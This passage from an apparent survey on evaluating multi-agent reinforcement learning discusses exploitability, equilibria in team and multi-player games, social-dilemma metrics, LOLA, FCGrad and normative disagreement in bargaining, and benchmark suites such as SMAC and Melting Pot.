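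Another option is to save earlier versions of an agent and test the current version against them. Beating only the previous version proves little, since an agent that cycles from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock beats its predecessor every time. Testing against all the saved versions reveals the cycle, because the wins and losses cancel out. But the saved versions play only in ways that training has already produced, so an agent can beat all of them and still have a weakness that none of them exploits.

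Matches against people show how strong an agent is in practice. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent to play a real-time strategy game using ordinary policy-gradient self-play. The agent beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18, and came first in all ten weekly rankings during two months on the public ladder.

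A longer series against one person can also be a modest test of exploitability. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) arranged 20 games of Stratego, a war game with hidden pieces, between their agent Ataraxos and the most decorated human player. The player knew that Ataraxos would not adapt, had time to look for weaknesses over the three weeks of play, and earned extra money for each win or draw. Ataraxos won 15 games, drew four and lost one. However, a trained exploiter would play far more than 20 games.

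### With three players, all three facts can fail

Any two-player game becomes zero-sum, with the players' incentives unchanged, if we add a third agent that has no choices and whose reward is minus the sum of the other two's. In the coordination game (2 each if both play A, 1 each if both play B, 0 otherwise), agent 1 still gets 2 in one equilibrium and 1 in another. If agent 1 plays A and agent 2 plays B, both get 0, so combining policies from different equilibria doesn't always produce an equilibrium. Playing A also can't guarantee agent 1 more than 0, because its return depends on what agent 2 does. With three or more players, the zero-sum condition therefore does little to make a game easier.

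Bakhtin and colleagues met this problem in full seven-player Diplomacy. They again trained DORA from scratch, then placed one copy of an agent among six copies of another. Equally good agents would each score 14.3%, or one seventh. SearchBot is an earlier agent built from human games. The "human-started" agent learned in much the same way as DORA but started from networks trained on human games.

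| One copy of | Among six copies of | Score of the single copy |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA, first training run | DORA, second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second training run | DORA, first training run | 3.2% |
| Human-started agent | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| DORA | Human-started agent | 2.2% |
| Human-started agent | DORA | 3.2% |

DORA and SearchBot each did worse than an equal share when playing among six copies of the other. If DORA were simply weaker, SearchBot should have done well among six DORAs. The two DORA runs, which differ only in their random seed, show the same pattern. Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that the agents probably reached different equilibria. Players in Diplomacy often need to support each other's attacks, and an order to support a move works only if it matches the move exactly, so an agent that expects one convention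 will fail among players who use another.

DORA scored 22.8% against six copies of DipNet, a weaker agent trained on human games, but SearchBot scored 49.4% against the same opponents. DORA's superhuman play in the two-player version thus did not carry over to groups with human-like conventions. A follow-up, *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022), uses human play to guide the learning.

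In games like this, low exploitability within one group of agents is not enough to show success. A useful evaluation also places a single agent from each group into the other, unfamiliar group and reports the scores for both placements.

Not every multi-player game is this difficult. Pluribus, a poker program, played six-player poker at a superhuman level without any such guarantee. Programs like it prepare a rough strategy for the whole game, called a blueprint, and refine part of it during play. Some refinement methods never increase exploitability in two-player games, but with three players, a refinement can shift rewards between the other two. In one of Li and Huang's examples, agent 1 switches to an action that lowers agent 2's reward by 1 and raises agent 3's by 1. Agent 1's reward stays the same, but agent 2 could now gain 1 by changing its policy, so the joint policy is no longer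 an equilibrium.

A 2026 result provides the first conditional guarantee for several players who act independently. After each refinement, the program calculates an upper limit on how much the best-response gap could have risen, and keeps the original strategy, or blueprint, if that limit is too high. In two very small poker games, Kuhn and Leduc, this check rejected every harmful refinement. It accepted 41% of refinements by a standard method in Kuhn poker and 86% in Leduc. With six players, the check took 27 seconds, compared with 170 minutes for the refinement. It ensures that refining a strategy does little harm, but it cannot make a poor blueprint good or reconcile players who have learned different conventions.

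### Teams bring back the coordination problem

Counting each team as one player is enough to show that a contest is zero-sum, but not to apply the minimax theorem if the teammates choose their actions separately. The two agents in the A-or-B example could be teammates and still settle on actions that earn them 1 each instead of 2.

Equilibria are harder to find when players compete in teams. For one player against one, an algorithm can find an equilibrium of a payoff table in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows manageably with the size of the table. *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2026) proves that for two players against two, finding even an approximate equilibrium is "PPAD-complete", which makes it as hard as in general-sum games. Nobody knows an efficient algorithm for PPAD-complete problems, and most researchers doubt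 that one exists. When a team faces a single player, the problem belongs to a class called CLS, which is no harder than PPAD but also has no known efficient algorithm for its hardest problems.

If teammates can agree on a joint random plan before the game, they can act as one player and the minimax theorem applies again. Otherwise, evaluators need to test the team against opponents that try to exploit it, and test its members with unfamiliar teammates.

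These hardness results concern the worst case, and learning can still produce strong teams. Sokota and colleagues applied the techniques behind Ataraxos to *dou dizhu*, a Chinese card game in which two "peasants" play against a "landlord", and their agents beat the best previous programs. These head-to-head matches show that the new agents are stronger, but they don't measure how hard the agents are to exploit.

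### Why averaging fails in general-sum games

The argument for averaging policies in self-play relied on the two agents' average rewards summing to zero, which they don't in Battle of the Sexes. Suppose the agents always meet, alternating between the two venues, so that each gets 2 and 1 in turn, an average of 1.5. Neither has any regret, because always going to its favourite venue would have earned it an average of only 1.

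But each agent's average policy is to visit each venue half the time. If the agents follow these policies independently, they meet half the time and each gets an average reward of 0.75. Either could then raise its average reward to 1 by always going to its favourite venue, so the average policies are not an equilibrium.

Garrido-Merchán notes that low-regret self-play generally leads to a "coarse correlated equilibrium". This is a pattern of joint play, such as the alternation between venues, in which no agent would gain by committing to one fixed policy beforehand. The agents may need a shared signal to reproduce that pattern after training. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) likewise finds no general guarantee that low-regret self-play reaches a Nash equilibrium in games with three or more players.

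## What counts as success in social dilemmas and bargaining games

In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, learning agents easily reach the only Nash equilibrium, mutual defection, which leaves both worse off than mutual cooperation. Reaching a Nash equilibrium is therefore not an adequate measure of success. Fatima, Jennings and Wooldridge (2024), in *Learning to Resolve Social Dilemmas*, add that when a game has several equilibria, the theory doesn't predict which one will occur. In one-shot Chicken, for example, it doesn't determine which agent gives way.

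### Repeated play and the folk theorem

Repetition helps because an agent can respond to what its co-player did earlier. "Grim trigger" is a policy that cooperates until the co-player defects and then defects forever. Garrido-Merchán calculates when two such agents have a reason to keep cooperating, using the payoffs R = 3, S = 0, T = 5 and P = 1. A reward that arrives t rounds from now counts γᵗ times as much as one that arrives now, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. Cooperating forever is worth 3 + 3γ + 3γ² + …, which equals 3/(1 − γ). An agent that defects gets 5 once and then 1 in every later round. Cooperation is at least as good if

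3/(1 − γ) ≥ 5 + γ/(1 − γ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − γ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4γ, so γ must be at least 1/2. The general threshold is (T − R)/(T − P).

| Discount factor | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.00 | 5.67 |
| 0.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| 0.6 | 7.50 | 6.50 |

An experiment that finds defection at γ = 0.4 and cooperation at γ = 0.6 may therefore have measured only this threshold, not the learning method. The threshold also depends on how the policy punishes. Tit-for-tat, which copies the co-player's last action, punishes a single defection for only one round. At γ = 0.6, an agent facing it does best by alternating between defection and cooperation, for a discounted return of 7.81. Tit-for-tat sustains cooperation only if γ is at least 2/3.

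Mutual defection remains an equilibrium at every discount factor, but there are many others, and the folk theorem describes the rewards they can produce. An agent's minmax value is the most it can get when its co-players try to minimize its reward, which is 1 per round in this game. For any pair of average rewards that the agents can reach together and that gives each of them more than its minmax value, some equilibrium of the repeated game produces that pair if γ is close enough to 1. The usual version of the theorem assumes that the agents see each other's past actions and share a source of random numbers. The theorem covers 3 for each agent, but also 4.3 for one and 1.01 for the other, so knowing that the agents reached an equilibrium tells us very little about their rewards.

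Sustaining cooperation takes memory as much as patience. A policy that ignores the past can only sustain an equilibrium of the one-shot game, so it can't sustain cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Garrido-Merchán points out that when only one of two methods uses a network with memory, comparing them mostly compares the networks. Even agents with memory have no reason to cooperate in a round they both know is the last, so they have none in the round before, and so on back to the start. It is therefore worth checking whether agents in a fixed-length episode can see how much time is left.

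### What each alternative leaves out

Equilibrium alone is a poor target, so researchers use other criteria. The table applies five of them to one-shot Chicken and to Battle of the Sexes. In Chicken, the agents get 3 each if both cooperate and 0 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other agent gets 1. In Battle of the Sexes, the agents get 2 and 1 if they meet at one venue, 1 and 2 if they meet at the other, and 0 each if they don't meet.

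| Criterion | Chicken | Battle of the Sexes | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | (4, 1), (1, 4), (2, 2) | (2, 1), (1, 2), (⅔, ⅔) | The total and its division |
| Correlated equilibrium, best equal split | (2⅔, 2⅔) | (1½, 1½) | Better outcomes that agents would abandon |
| Pareto optimality, without randomness | (3, 3), (4, 1), (1, 4) | (2, 1), (1, 2) | Division and incentives |
| Highest total | (3, 3) | (2, 1), (1, 2) | Division and incentives |
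| Highest minimum | (3, 3) | (1½, 1½) | The total and incentives |

In a correlated equilibrium, an outside signal, like a traffic light, recommends an action to each agent, and no agent that has seen its recommendation can expect to gain by ignoring it. (In the coarse version that low-regret self-play leads to, agents decide whether to follow the signal before seeing it.) In Chicken, suppose the signal picks one of the three outcomes other than mutual defection, each with probability 1/3. An agent told to defect knows that its co-player will cooperate, so it gets 4 by obeying and 3 by disobeying. An agent told to cooperate knows that its co-player is equally likely to cooperate or defect, so it averages (3 + 1)/2 = 2 by obeying and (4 + 0)/2 = 2 by disobeying. So neither agent gains by disobeying, and each averages 2⅔, compared with 2 in the equilibrium where they randomize independently.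 A signal can't raise the average to 3 each, because both agents would always have to cooperate, and an agent that is sure of its co-player's cooperation would defect.

Pareto optimality is a weak criterion. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it rules out only mutual defection and allows outcomes in which one agent exploits the other. Maximizing social welfare, the sum of the agents' rewards, is stricter. Any outcome with the highest total is also Pareto-optimal, because giving one agent more without giving another less would raise the total. But in Battle of the Sexes the total is the same whichever venue the agents coordinate on, and in any game it depends on the units of each agent's reward.

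Fairness measures depend on how returns are divided among the agents. If the agents choose the venue by flipping a coin that both can see, each gets an average of 1½. This raises the smaller return from 1 to 1½ and the product of the two returns from 2 to 2¼. The product's main advantage over the total is that changing one agent's units doesn't affect which outcome scores highest. But a single return of zero makes the product zero no matter how well the other agents do, and negative returns can make it meaningless. Bargaining theorists therefore first subtract from each agent's return what that agent would get without an agreement.

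None of the last three criteria depends on incentives. Mutual cooperation in Chicken satisfies all of them, although either agent would gain by defecting alone.

### What to measure

Because no single number is enough, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, propose four. They use an orchard much like Harvest. For N agents with returns Rᵢ in an episode of T steps, averaged over episodes where needed, the measures are:

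- **Efficiency**, the total return per step, Σᵢ Rᵢ / T.
- **Equality**, 1 − Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (2N Σᵢ Rᵢ), which is 1 if all returns are equal.
- **Sustainability**, the average time step at which agents collect their rewards. Steady harvesting over 1,000 steps gives about 500, while stripping the orchard in the first 200 gives about 100.
- **Peace**, the average number of agents in play, meaning not suspended after a hit from another agent's beam.

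Equality scores are hard to compare across groups of different sizes because the lowest possible score for N agents is 1/N, which occurs when one agent gets everything. A score of 0.5 is therefore the worst possible for two agents but well above the minimum of 1/12 for twelve. Like the product of returns, the equality score is also unreliable when returns can be negative.

Perolat and colleagues' main experiment shows why total return isn't enough to measure success. Their independent learners at first moved at random and did well, because plenty of apples survived. After about 900 episodes, they harvested so efficiently that the orchard was bare halfway through each episode, and at the low point they collected less than half as many apples as they had by acting randomly. From about episode 1,500, the total recovered and slightly passed its original level. By then the agents had learned to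 shoot each other with a beam. Each hit removed an agent for 25 steps, which left fewer agents to eat the apples. Someone who saw only the total return might conclude that the agents had learned restraint. Peace fell steadily while efficiency and sustainability rose, and when the researchers disabled the beam, the learned policies were much less sustainable.

Counting cooperative acts can also mislead. Guo and colleagues include these counts in their SocialJax environments, measuring cleaned river tiles in Clean Up and uneaten apples in Commons Harvest. They found that strongly altruistic agents in Commons Harvest sometimes left apples for others but nobody ate them, which raised the cooperation score and lowered the total return.

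Another measure of success is how well an agent does against a defector. The table shows undiscounted total rewards over ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 5.

| Policy | Against a copy of itself | Against a constant defector | The defector's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 30 | 0 | 50 |
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 9 | 14 |
| Always defect | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The first two policies score the same in self-play, although one of them is easy to exploit. Testing against a constant defector isn't enough either. Against tit-for-tat at γ = 0.6, constant defection earns less than cooperation, so tit-for-tat looks safe, but a learner could find that alternating between defection and cooperation earns more. A better test is to train an exploiter against the policy, as in zero-sum games, and report both agents' returns. Garrido-Merchán describes a less obvious threat, which Press and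 Dyson discovered in 2012. A policy that depends only on the previous round can fix the ratio between the two agents' gains, which pushes a co-player that learns to maximize its own return towards a lopsided division.

### Training on the summed reward

Giving every agent the sum of all rewards turns a social dilemma into a common-reward game, in which no agent can gain at another's expense. If the agents then cooperate, it is a mistake to conclude that the method solved the dilemma, because the experiment didn't test whether they would cooperate when they could gain by defecting. It may still show something useful, such as that the agents can work out who should clean the river.

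Policies trained on a common reward can also be fragile. In Guo and colleagues' Schelling diagram for the open map of Commons Harvest, one defector was enough to severely reduce the agents' returns, because it took the last apple in a patch and nothing grew back there. On the closed map, where the apples are in two separate rooms, it took more than one defector to reduce returns severely.

The collective return does not measure how the burden is divided among agents. Kim and Sycara (2025), in *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment*, note that training on the collective return in Clean Up encourages some agents to clean all the time and never eat an apple. Nandi and Eliott (2025), in *Cooperation as a Black Box*, warn against a related mistake, which is to assume that agents that coordinate well in cooperative benchmarks are morally aligned.

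Summing the agents' rewards is arguably not cheating when one owner cares only about the total. If one company owns every robot in a warehouse, the robots' interests conflict only because someone chose to reward them separately. Kim and Sycara's example of a mixed-motive problem is a set of traffic-light controllers that each reduce congestion at one junction at the expense of the wider network. A city that runs all the junctions can change the rewards. Summing is then the right design, and the accurate claim is that the method found a good team policy. This argument doesn't apply to agents with different owners, who would each have to agree to share rewards and keep to the agreement. Nor does it apply if the owner cares how returns are divided, as a city might if drivers in one neighbourhood always had to wait.

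Researchers can test whether a good team policy is also an equilibrium of the original game by freezing all the agents but one after training and letting that one continue learning from its own original reward. If it learns to defect and earns more, the team policy is not an equilibrium.

### Independent learners, LOLA and later methods

Independent learners treat their co-players as part of the environment, and in social dilemmas they often end up defecting. LOLA, short for "Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness", was an influential attempt to change this without changing the rewards. Foerster and colleagues published it in 2018. Each agent still maximizes its own return, but takes into account that its co-player is learning too. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the numbers that define the two agents' policies and V₁ and V₂ are their expected returns, agent 1 changes θ₁ by

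δ ∇θ₁V₁ + δη (∇θ₂V₁)ᵀ ∇θ₁∇θ₂V₂,

where δ and η set the step sizes. The first term is ordinary learning. In the second, ∇θ₁∇θ₂V₂ describes how a change in agent 1's policy would alter the direction in which agent 2 learns, and ∇θ₂V₁ describes how much that matters to agent 1. An agent that returns cooperation for cooperation makes cooperating more profitable for its co-player, which then learns to cooperate more, and this benefits the first agent.

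Influencing a co-player's learning can favour cooperation only if the agents can react to one another, so the correction needs policies with memory. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, where agents can't react, let θ₁ and θ₂ be their probabilities of cooperating. The derivative ∇θ₁∇θ₂V₂ is R + P − T − S. If R = 3, P = 1, T = 4 and S = 0, the derivative is 0 and the correction vanishes. If T = 5 instead, the derivative is −1 and the correction pushes agent 1 towards defection.

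Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) found in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* that LOLA agents cooperated in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma even with partners from other training runs. The exact version of LOLA requires each agent to know its co-player's reward function during training, which is a strong assumption if the agents have different owners. Like LOLA, the equilibrium-selection method by Shcherbinin and colleagues (2026) accounts for how partners learn.

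Many other methods change what agents maximize. Several of them can be compared on the same tasks in SocialJax. "Half weight" means an agent values a co-player's reward half as much as its own. The "altruistic" agents use social value orientation, which penalizes an agent when the balance between its own reward and its co-players' average differs from a target. Here, the target is for the co-players to get all the reward.

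| Environment | Own reward | Half weight | Common reward | Altruistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Up | 0 | 1,780 | 970 | 1,411 |
| Commons Harvest, open map | 67 | 283 | 420 | 255 |
| Coop Mining | 446 | 741 | 726 | 648 |
| Gift Refinement | 105 | 299 | 505 | 228 |

A fully shared reward does not always produce the highest total reward. In Clean Up, agents with half weight earned almost twice as much as those with a common reward, though their results varied more between runs (a standard deviation of 340, against 90). Guo and colleagues suggest that keeping some individual reward makes credit assignment easier. Wei and colleagues mention another problem with a joint return, the "lazy agent", which learns to do little because it gets the same reward anyway. In Gift Refinement, by contrast, any step away from a common reward lowered the total.

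Aiming for an equal balance between an agent's reward and its co-players' average was not enough in Clean Up, where the return was only 51. This may be because agents who all earn nothing already have equal rewards.

Kim and Sycara try to raise the total and equalize returns together. Their method, FCGrad, gives each agent two learning directions, one that would increase its own return and one that would increase the group's average. It then follows these steps:

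1. If the two directions are compatible, the agent follows a weighted combination of them.
2. If they conflict, the agent checks whether its own return or the group average is currently lower.
3. It follows the direction that would raise the lower one, after removing the part that would reduce the other.

Suppose an agent's own direction is (1, 0) and the group's is (−1, 1), so the two conflict. If the agent is worse off than average, removing the part of its direction that opposes the group's leaves (½, ½). A small step in the resulting direction raises the agent's return and, to a first approximation, leaves the group's average unchanged. An agent stuck with the cleaning can therefore move towards the apples, but only in ways that don't hurt the group.

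Kim and Sycara prove that neither return falls and the gap between them shrinks to zero, under assumptions that include conflicts recurring until the gap closes. If this holds for every agent, all returns become equal. However, they analyze a change to one agent's policy, while in training the co-players' policies change too. In experiments on modified versions of Coins, Clean Up and Harvest, FCGrad achieved higher social welfare than the comparison methods while keeping returns fair.

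One definition of fairness counts only the rewards that come from the task. In some earlier methods, apple-pickers give part of their reward to cleaners, and the division looks much fairer if these gifts are counted. Researchers who report an equality score should therefore state which rewards it includes.

Unlike LOLA, these reward-changing methods show what agents would do if their designers changed their rewards to take others into account. Their results therefore support a claim about a dilemma between selfish agents only if each designer has a reason to adopt the method.

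### Bargaining games, where fair outcomes compete

Stastny and colleagues argue that methods that produce cooperation in the usual social dilemmas can fail in bargaining problems, which are harder. The Prisoner's Dilemma and Coins each have one obvious way to cooperate, so developers who train their agents separately will probably aim for the same outcome. A bargaining problem has several Pareto-optimal equilibria, and the agents prefer different ones.

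Battle of the Sexes is a bargaining problem, but a mild one. It is symmetric, so any measure of welfare that ignores which agent gets which return will approve of tossing a coin. Stastny and colleagues therefore concentrate on an asymmetric version:

| | Agent 2 goes to venue 1 | Agent 2 goes to venue 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 goes to venue 1** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Agent 1 goes to venue 2** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

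Venue 1 has the higher total payoff, 5 instead of 4. Venue 2 has the higher minimum, 2 instead of 1. Tossing a coin between them gives average payoffs of 3 and 1½, whose product, 4½, is higher than the 4 that either venue gives. Maximizing the total, the minimum and the product are all reasonable principles, but here each leads to a different policy. The principles do rule out some outcomes, since (15, 10) is better than (1, 11) by all three. But when developers pick different reasonable principles for their agents, the agents may fail to cooperate even though each is trying to be fair. Stastny and colleagues call this normative disagreement.

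They tested it in four environments. The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game (Coins) are social dilemmas with one cooperative outcome. The third is the asymmetric game above, played repeatedly. The fourth is an asymmetric Coin Game that is both a social dilemma and a bargaining problem. Two agents can collect a "cooperation coin" only by stepping on it together. This gives the highest total reward but benefits one agent more. Only one agent can benefit from each "disagreement coin", so letting the disadvantaged agent take some of them makes the division more equal.

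The experiments used LOLA and a method based on approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT). The amTFT-based method learns a cooperative joint policy that maximizes a chosen measure of welfare, and switches to a punishment policy if the co-player appears to defect. In one version, welfare is the sum of the players' rewards, and in the other it is that sum minus a penalty for inequality.

In the two ordinary dilemmas, agents from separate training runs generally cooperated. In the bargaining problems, they did slightly worse when they shared a principle and much worse when they didn't. Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, an earlier working draft, give average rewards per round for the asymmetric venue game, over 40 runs or pairings:

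| Pairing | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| LOLA, trained together | 2.69 | 1.34 |
| LOLA, from separate runs | 1.30 | 0.70 |
| amTFT, both maximize the total, separate runs | 3.87 | 0.97 |
| amTFT, both penalize inequality, separate runs | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| amTFT, different principles | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Nearly every LOLA run ended close to one of three sensible conventions: always going to venue 1, always going to venue 2, or alternating. Problems arose when agents that had learned different conventions were paired. With amTFT, one agent kept going to venue 1 and the other to venue 2, so they never met. As in Hanabi, the problem did not show up in self-play scores, but here the agents also prefer different conventions.

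The zeros show what happens when principles clash, but they don't measure how often a clash would occur, because the researchers chose the two principles and discarded runs in which an agent trained to maximize the total learned the equal outcome instead.

Results in the asymmetric Coin Game were less uniform and depended on which agent followed which principle. The score is 0 if cooperation fails completely and 1 if the outcome is the best possible under at least one of the two principles. It was 0.12 when agent 1 maximized the total and agent 2 penalized inequality, and 0.92 when the principles were swapped. A clash probably does harm only when each agent demands more than the other's principle allows. A disadvantaged agent that penalizes inequality takes disagreement coins, which its co-player treats as defection and punishes. An advantaged agent that penalizes inequality offers a concession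 that its co-player doesn't demand. Averaging the two scores would give 0.52 and hide this difference.

As a remedy, Stastny and colleagues give an agent a list of acceptable principles. If its co-player seems to be following another principle on the list, the agent picks again at random from the list instead of punishing, but it still punishes real defection. In the pairing that had scored 0.12, making only agent 2 flexible in this way raised the score to 0.69, while making only agent 1 or both agents flexible raised it to 0.91.

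However, a flexible agent can be exploited. If agent 2 insists on its part of an equilibrium that it favours, then by the definition of an equilibrium, agent 1 can do no better than concede and play its own part. But if agent 1 always concedes, agent 2's developer gains by making agent 2 inflexible. In the venue game, a flexible agent 1 that could have had 4 gets 2 against a co-player that accepts only the equal outcome.

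Developers could agree on a principle beforehand. According to the draft, this may be easy in small games, but full coordination is likely to become impractical as systems grow more complex. The draft's alternative is for agents to announce their lists and choose at random from the principles they share, but a developer can still gain by listing only its favourite. The experiments also assume that agents know each other's rewards, which real negotiators may have reason to misreport.

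Kim and Sycara's later work addresses part of the problem with FCGrad, a method designed to equalize the agents' returns. One of their test games is a Coin Game in which coins of one colour appear more often, which gives one agent better opportunities. Two developers who both use FCGrad have already agreed on equality as the principle, but a developer who prefers the highest total return could still field an agent that clashes with theirs.

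## Choosing a set of test games and the risk of using only one kind

Because success means something different in each class, a good result in one kind of game is weak evidence about the others. Researchers have nevertheless tended to concentrate on a few kinds. In 2020, Dafoe and colleagues used keywords such as "chess" and "social dilemma" to sort multi-agent papers by whether the agents' interests coincided, conflicted or did some of each, then compared which kinds different fields cite. Around 10–15% of the multi-agent citations in machine learning and reinforcement learning papers were to work on pure conflict, compared with 2% in economics papers and 4% in other multi-agent papers. These figures measure attention rather than test practice, since a paper can cite work on chess without testing on it, and keywords sort papers only roughly.

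*Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2022) reviewed testing practice in 75 papers from 2016 to 2022, covering only common-reward research. It found that many papers used a single environment, such as the StarCraft battles in SMAC or the particle tasks. The survey predates nearly all tests of language-model agents.

The surveys point to separate risks in testing on too few tasks and testing on too few classes of game. Someone who tests only on StarCraft battles may mistake a trick that suits those battles for skill at common-reward games in general. Testing on thirty varied common-reward games reduces that risk, but still doesn't show how the method behaves when the agents' interests differ.

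### Too few tasks within a class

SMAC has many maps, and researchers never agreed on which ones to use. Gorsane and colleagues reanalysed the original SMAC results for four methods on 14 maps. QMIX performed best across all 14, but on a typical smaller selection of two easy, two medium and two hard maps, QMIX and VDN performed equally well and VDN learned faster. The choice of maps alone can therefore change the ranking. Published scores for QMIX on the same map also differed widely, even between papers that used the same game version and training time. A third of the papers gave no proper measure of uncertainty.

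The StarCraft battles also require less coordination than they appear to. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) trained agents that, at test time, knew only which unit they were and how many steps had passed, so they could at best learn a schedule of actions. On several maps, these agents won as often as agents that could see the battle. On others they did worse but still won often, and they failed to learn a good policy on only four maps.

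The blind agents succeeded because each map started every battle with the same units in the same places, and little that happened afterwards was random. All the agents could count steps, so they could follow a memorised plan without observing the battle or informing one another. But much of the difficulty of a common-reward game comes from having to act together on different, incomplete information. SMACv2 restores this difficulty by randomly choosing new teams and starting positions for every battle. In an optional harder version, only the first agent to spot an enemy is certain to see it, so teammates who can't see the enemy have to infer its position from that agent's behaviour.

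Some methods that had been among the best did badly outside StarCraft. Papadopoulos and colleagues ran 11 methods on common-reward tasks without opponents. The table shows results for eight of the methods on four of the tasks. The first four methods are standard. The other four give agents extra rewards for exploring, and had achieved leading results on StarCraft, football or both.

| Method | Foraging, 7 agents (best 1) | "Tiny" warehouse (hard mode), 4 agents | Overcooked, small room | Cooperative Pong |
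|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAA2C | 0.71 | 6.87 | 286.80 | −0.33 |
| MAPPO | 0.57 | 17.10 | 280.00 | 13.22 |
| QMIX | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 199.57 |
| QPLEX | 0.00 | 11.73 | 86.67 | 197.78 |
| EOI | 0.04 | 12.09 | 280.00 | −1.64 |
| EMC | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 196.50 |
| MASER | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 104.25 |
| CDS | 0.00 | 27.37 | 186.67 | 197.13 |

QMIX did better than MAPPO on Pong but worse in every other column, so someone who tested only on Pong would choose QMIX. EMC and MASER scored at or near zero on three of the four tasks, although they were designed for rare rewards. Papadopoulos and colleagues think this is because both methods use estimated values to decide what to explore, and those estimates are misleading until the agents have found some reward. CDS did much better in the warehouse, and the researchers credit its balance between making agents behave differently and letting them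 share useful experience.

The results come from the settings recommended in the original papers or software, with little tuning, so they show how well the methods work as published, not how well they could work with more tuning. Papoudakis and colleagues had concluded that value decomposition needs frequent rewards. QPLEX's warehouse score qualifies that conclusion, though the score varied a great deal between runs.

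Training time is another reason to test in more than one environment. On the three warehouse tasks, EMC took an average of 19 days to train, while MAA2C took nine hours and scored higher on every task.

### Melting Pot: familiar map, unfamiliar co-players

A varied set of tasks can still give a misleading picture if agents meet only the partners they trained with. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, divide each test into two parts. The "substrate" is the map, its objects and the rules. The "background population" is a set of agents that the designers trained separately and keep out of training. Researchers can train their own agents, called focal agents, on the substrate for as long as they like. At test time, the focal agents share it with background agents they have never met and can't learn any further.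 Their score is the average return of the m focal agents:

score = (1/m) Σ Rᵢ, summed over the focal agents only.

The tests come in three modes:

- **Resident mode:** focal agents are the majority. This tests whether their way of cooperating survives a few strangers.
- **Visitor mode:** focal agents are the minority. This often tests whether they can recognise and follow the conventions of the majority.
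- **Universalization mode:** copies of one focal agent fill every place. An agent that never cleans the river because a particular partner always does will fail here.

The designers make background agents by rewarding them for chosen behaviours and, where necessary, joining those behaviours with a short script. One agent in Clean Up, for example, cleans only when others are cleaning. Making new background agents this way takes much less work than designing new games.

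Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues used 21 substrates and about 85 test scenarios to compare three learning methods. Each method had a selfish version, in which agents learned from their own rewards, and a "prosocial" version, in which they learned from the group's average. Prosocial training turns the substrate into a common-reward game, but the test still scores agents on their original rewards, so these agents are trained in one class of game and tested in another.

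On average, the prosocial agents did worse than the selfish ones. In Stag Hunt and a version of Battle of the Sexes, two of the three methods produced prosocial agents that matched the selfish ones during training but scored much closer to random play with new co-players. They had trained only with cooperators, so defectors could exploit them. In Clean Up, however, only prosocial agents learned to do clearly better than random play.

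*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded the suite to more than 50 substrates and 250 scenarios. The games range from zero-sum to common-reward, and most fall in between. Prosocial agents again did worse overall, but this time they did best in several games, including Stag Hunt, the Prisoner's Dilemma and two versions of Commons Harvest. The finding that shared-reward training makes agents less robust is thus an average over a suite and doesn't predict the result for a particular game.

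The ranking of the three learning methods also changed. The method that came last in 2021 came first in 2022, probably because Agapiou and colleagues gave it a component for handling rewards of different sizes, which only the winning method had in 2021.

The comparison also depends on whose rewards the score counts. Background agents earned more on average when they played with prosocial agents, but the focal agents' score leaves out that benefit. A car maker might care mainly about how its own cars fare among strangers, while city officials would also care about everyone else on the road.

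Scaling the scores can also make results misleading. Melting Pot scales them so that the worst agent gets 0 and the best gets 1. Random agents and specially trained exploiters were meant to be the reference points. In Coins, the random agent does so badly that every trained agent looks good by comparison, although none learned to cooperate. In one kitchen scenario, the random agent did best because it stayed out of the way of its competent partners. Reporting raw returns would make both problems easier to spot.

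### Suites for several classes and for language models

Four newer suites test language models or a wider range of reward rules. *VS-BENCH* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests 15 vision-language models, which take both images and text as input, on ten games. Three games are cooperative (identical rewards), four are competitive (zero-sum) and three are mixed-motive (neither). For each game, a score of 0 matches random play and 100 matches a reference agent called the oracle. The best model, o3, averaged 31.4, while 26 human participants averaged 62.7. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores don't show what current models can do, but the differences between games are still informative.

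Pant and Yu (2026), in *Coopetition-Gym v1*, varied the reward rule instead of the game. "Coopetition" is a business term for firms that cooperate and compete at the same time, and four of the 20 environments model real cases, including Apple's App Store. The same actions always produce the same payoffs, but there are three ways to turn payoffs into rewards:

- **Private:** each agent receives its own payoff.
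- **Integrated:** each agent also receives a weighted share of its partners' payoffs.
- **Cooperative:** every agent receives the average payoff, which makes the game common-reward.

Pant and Yu trained 16 learning methods under each reward rule. Unlike comparisons between different games, this design can show whether a result depends on the environment or on the reward rule.

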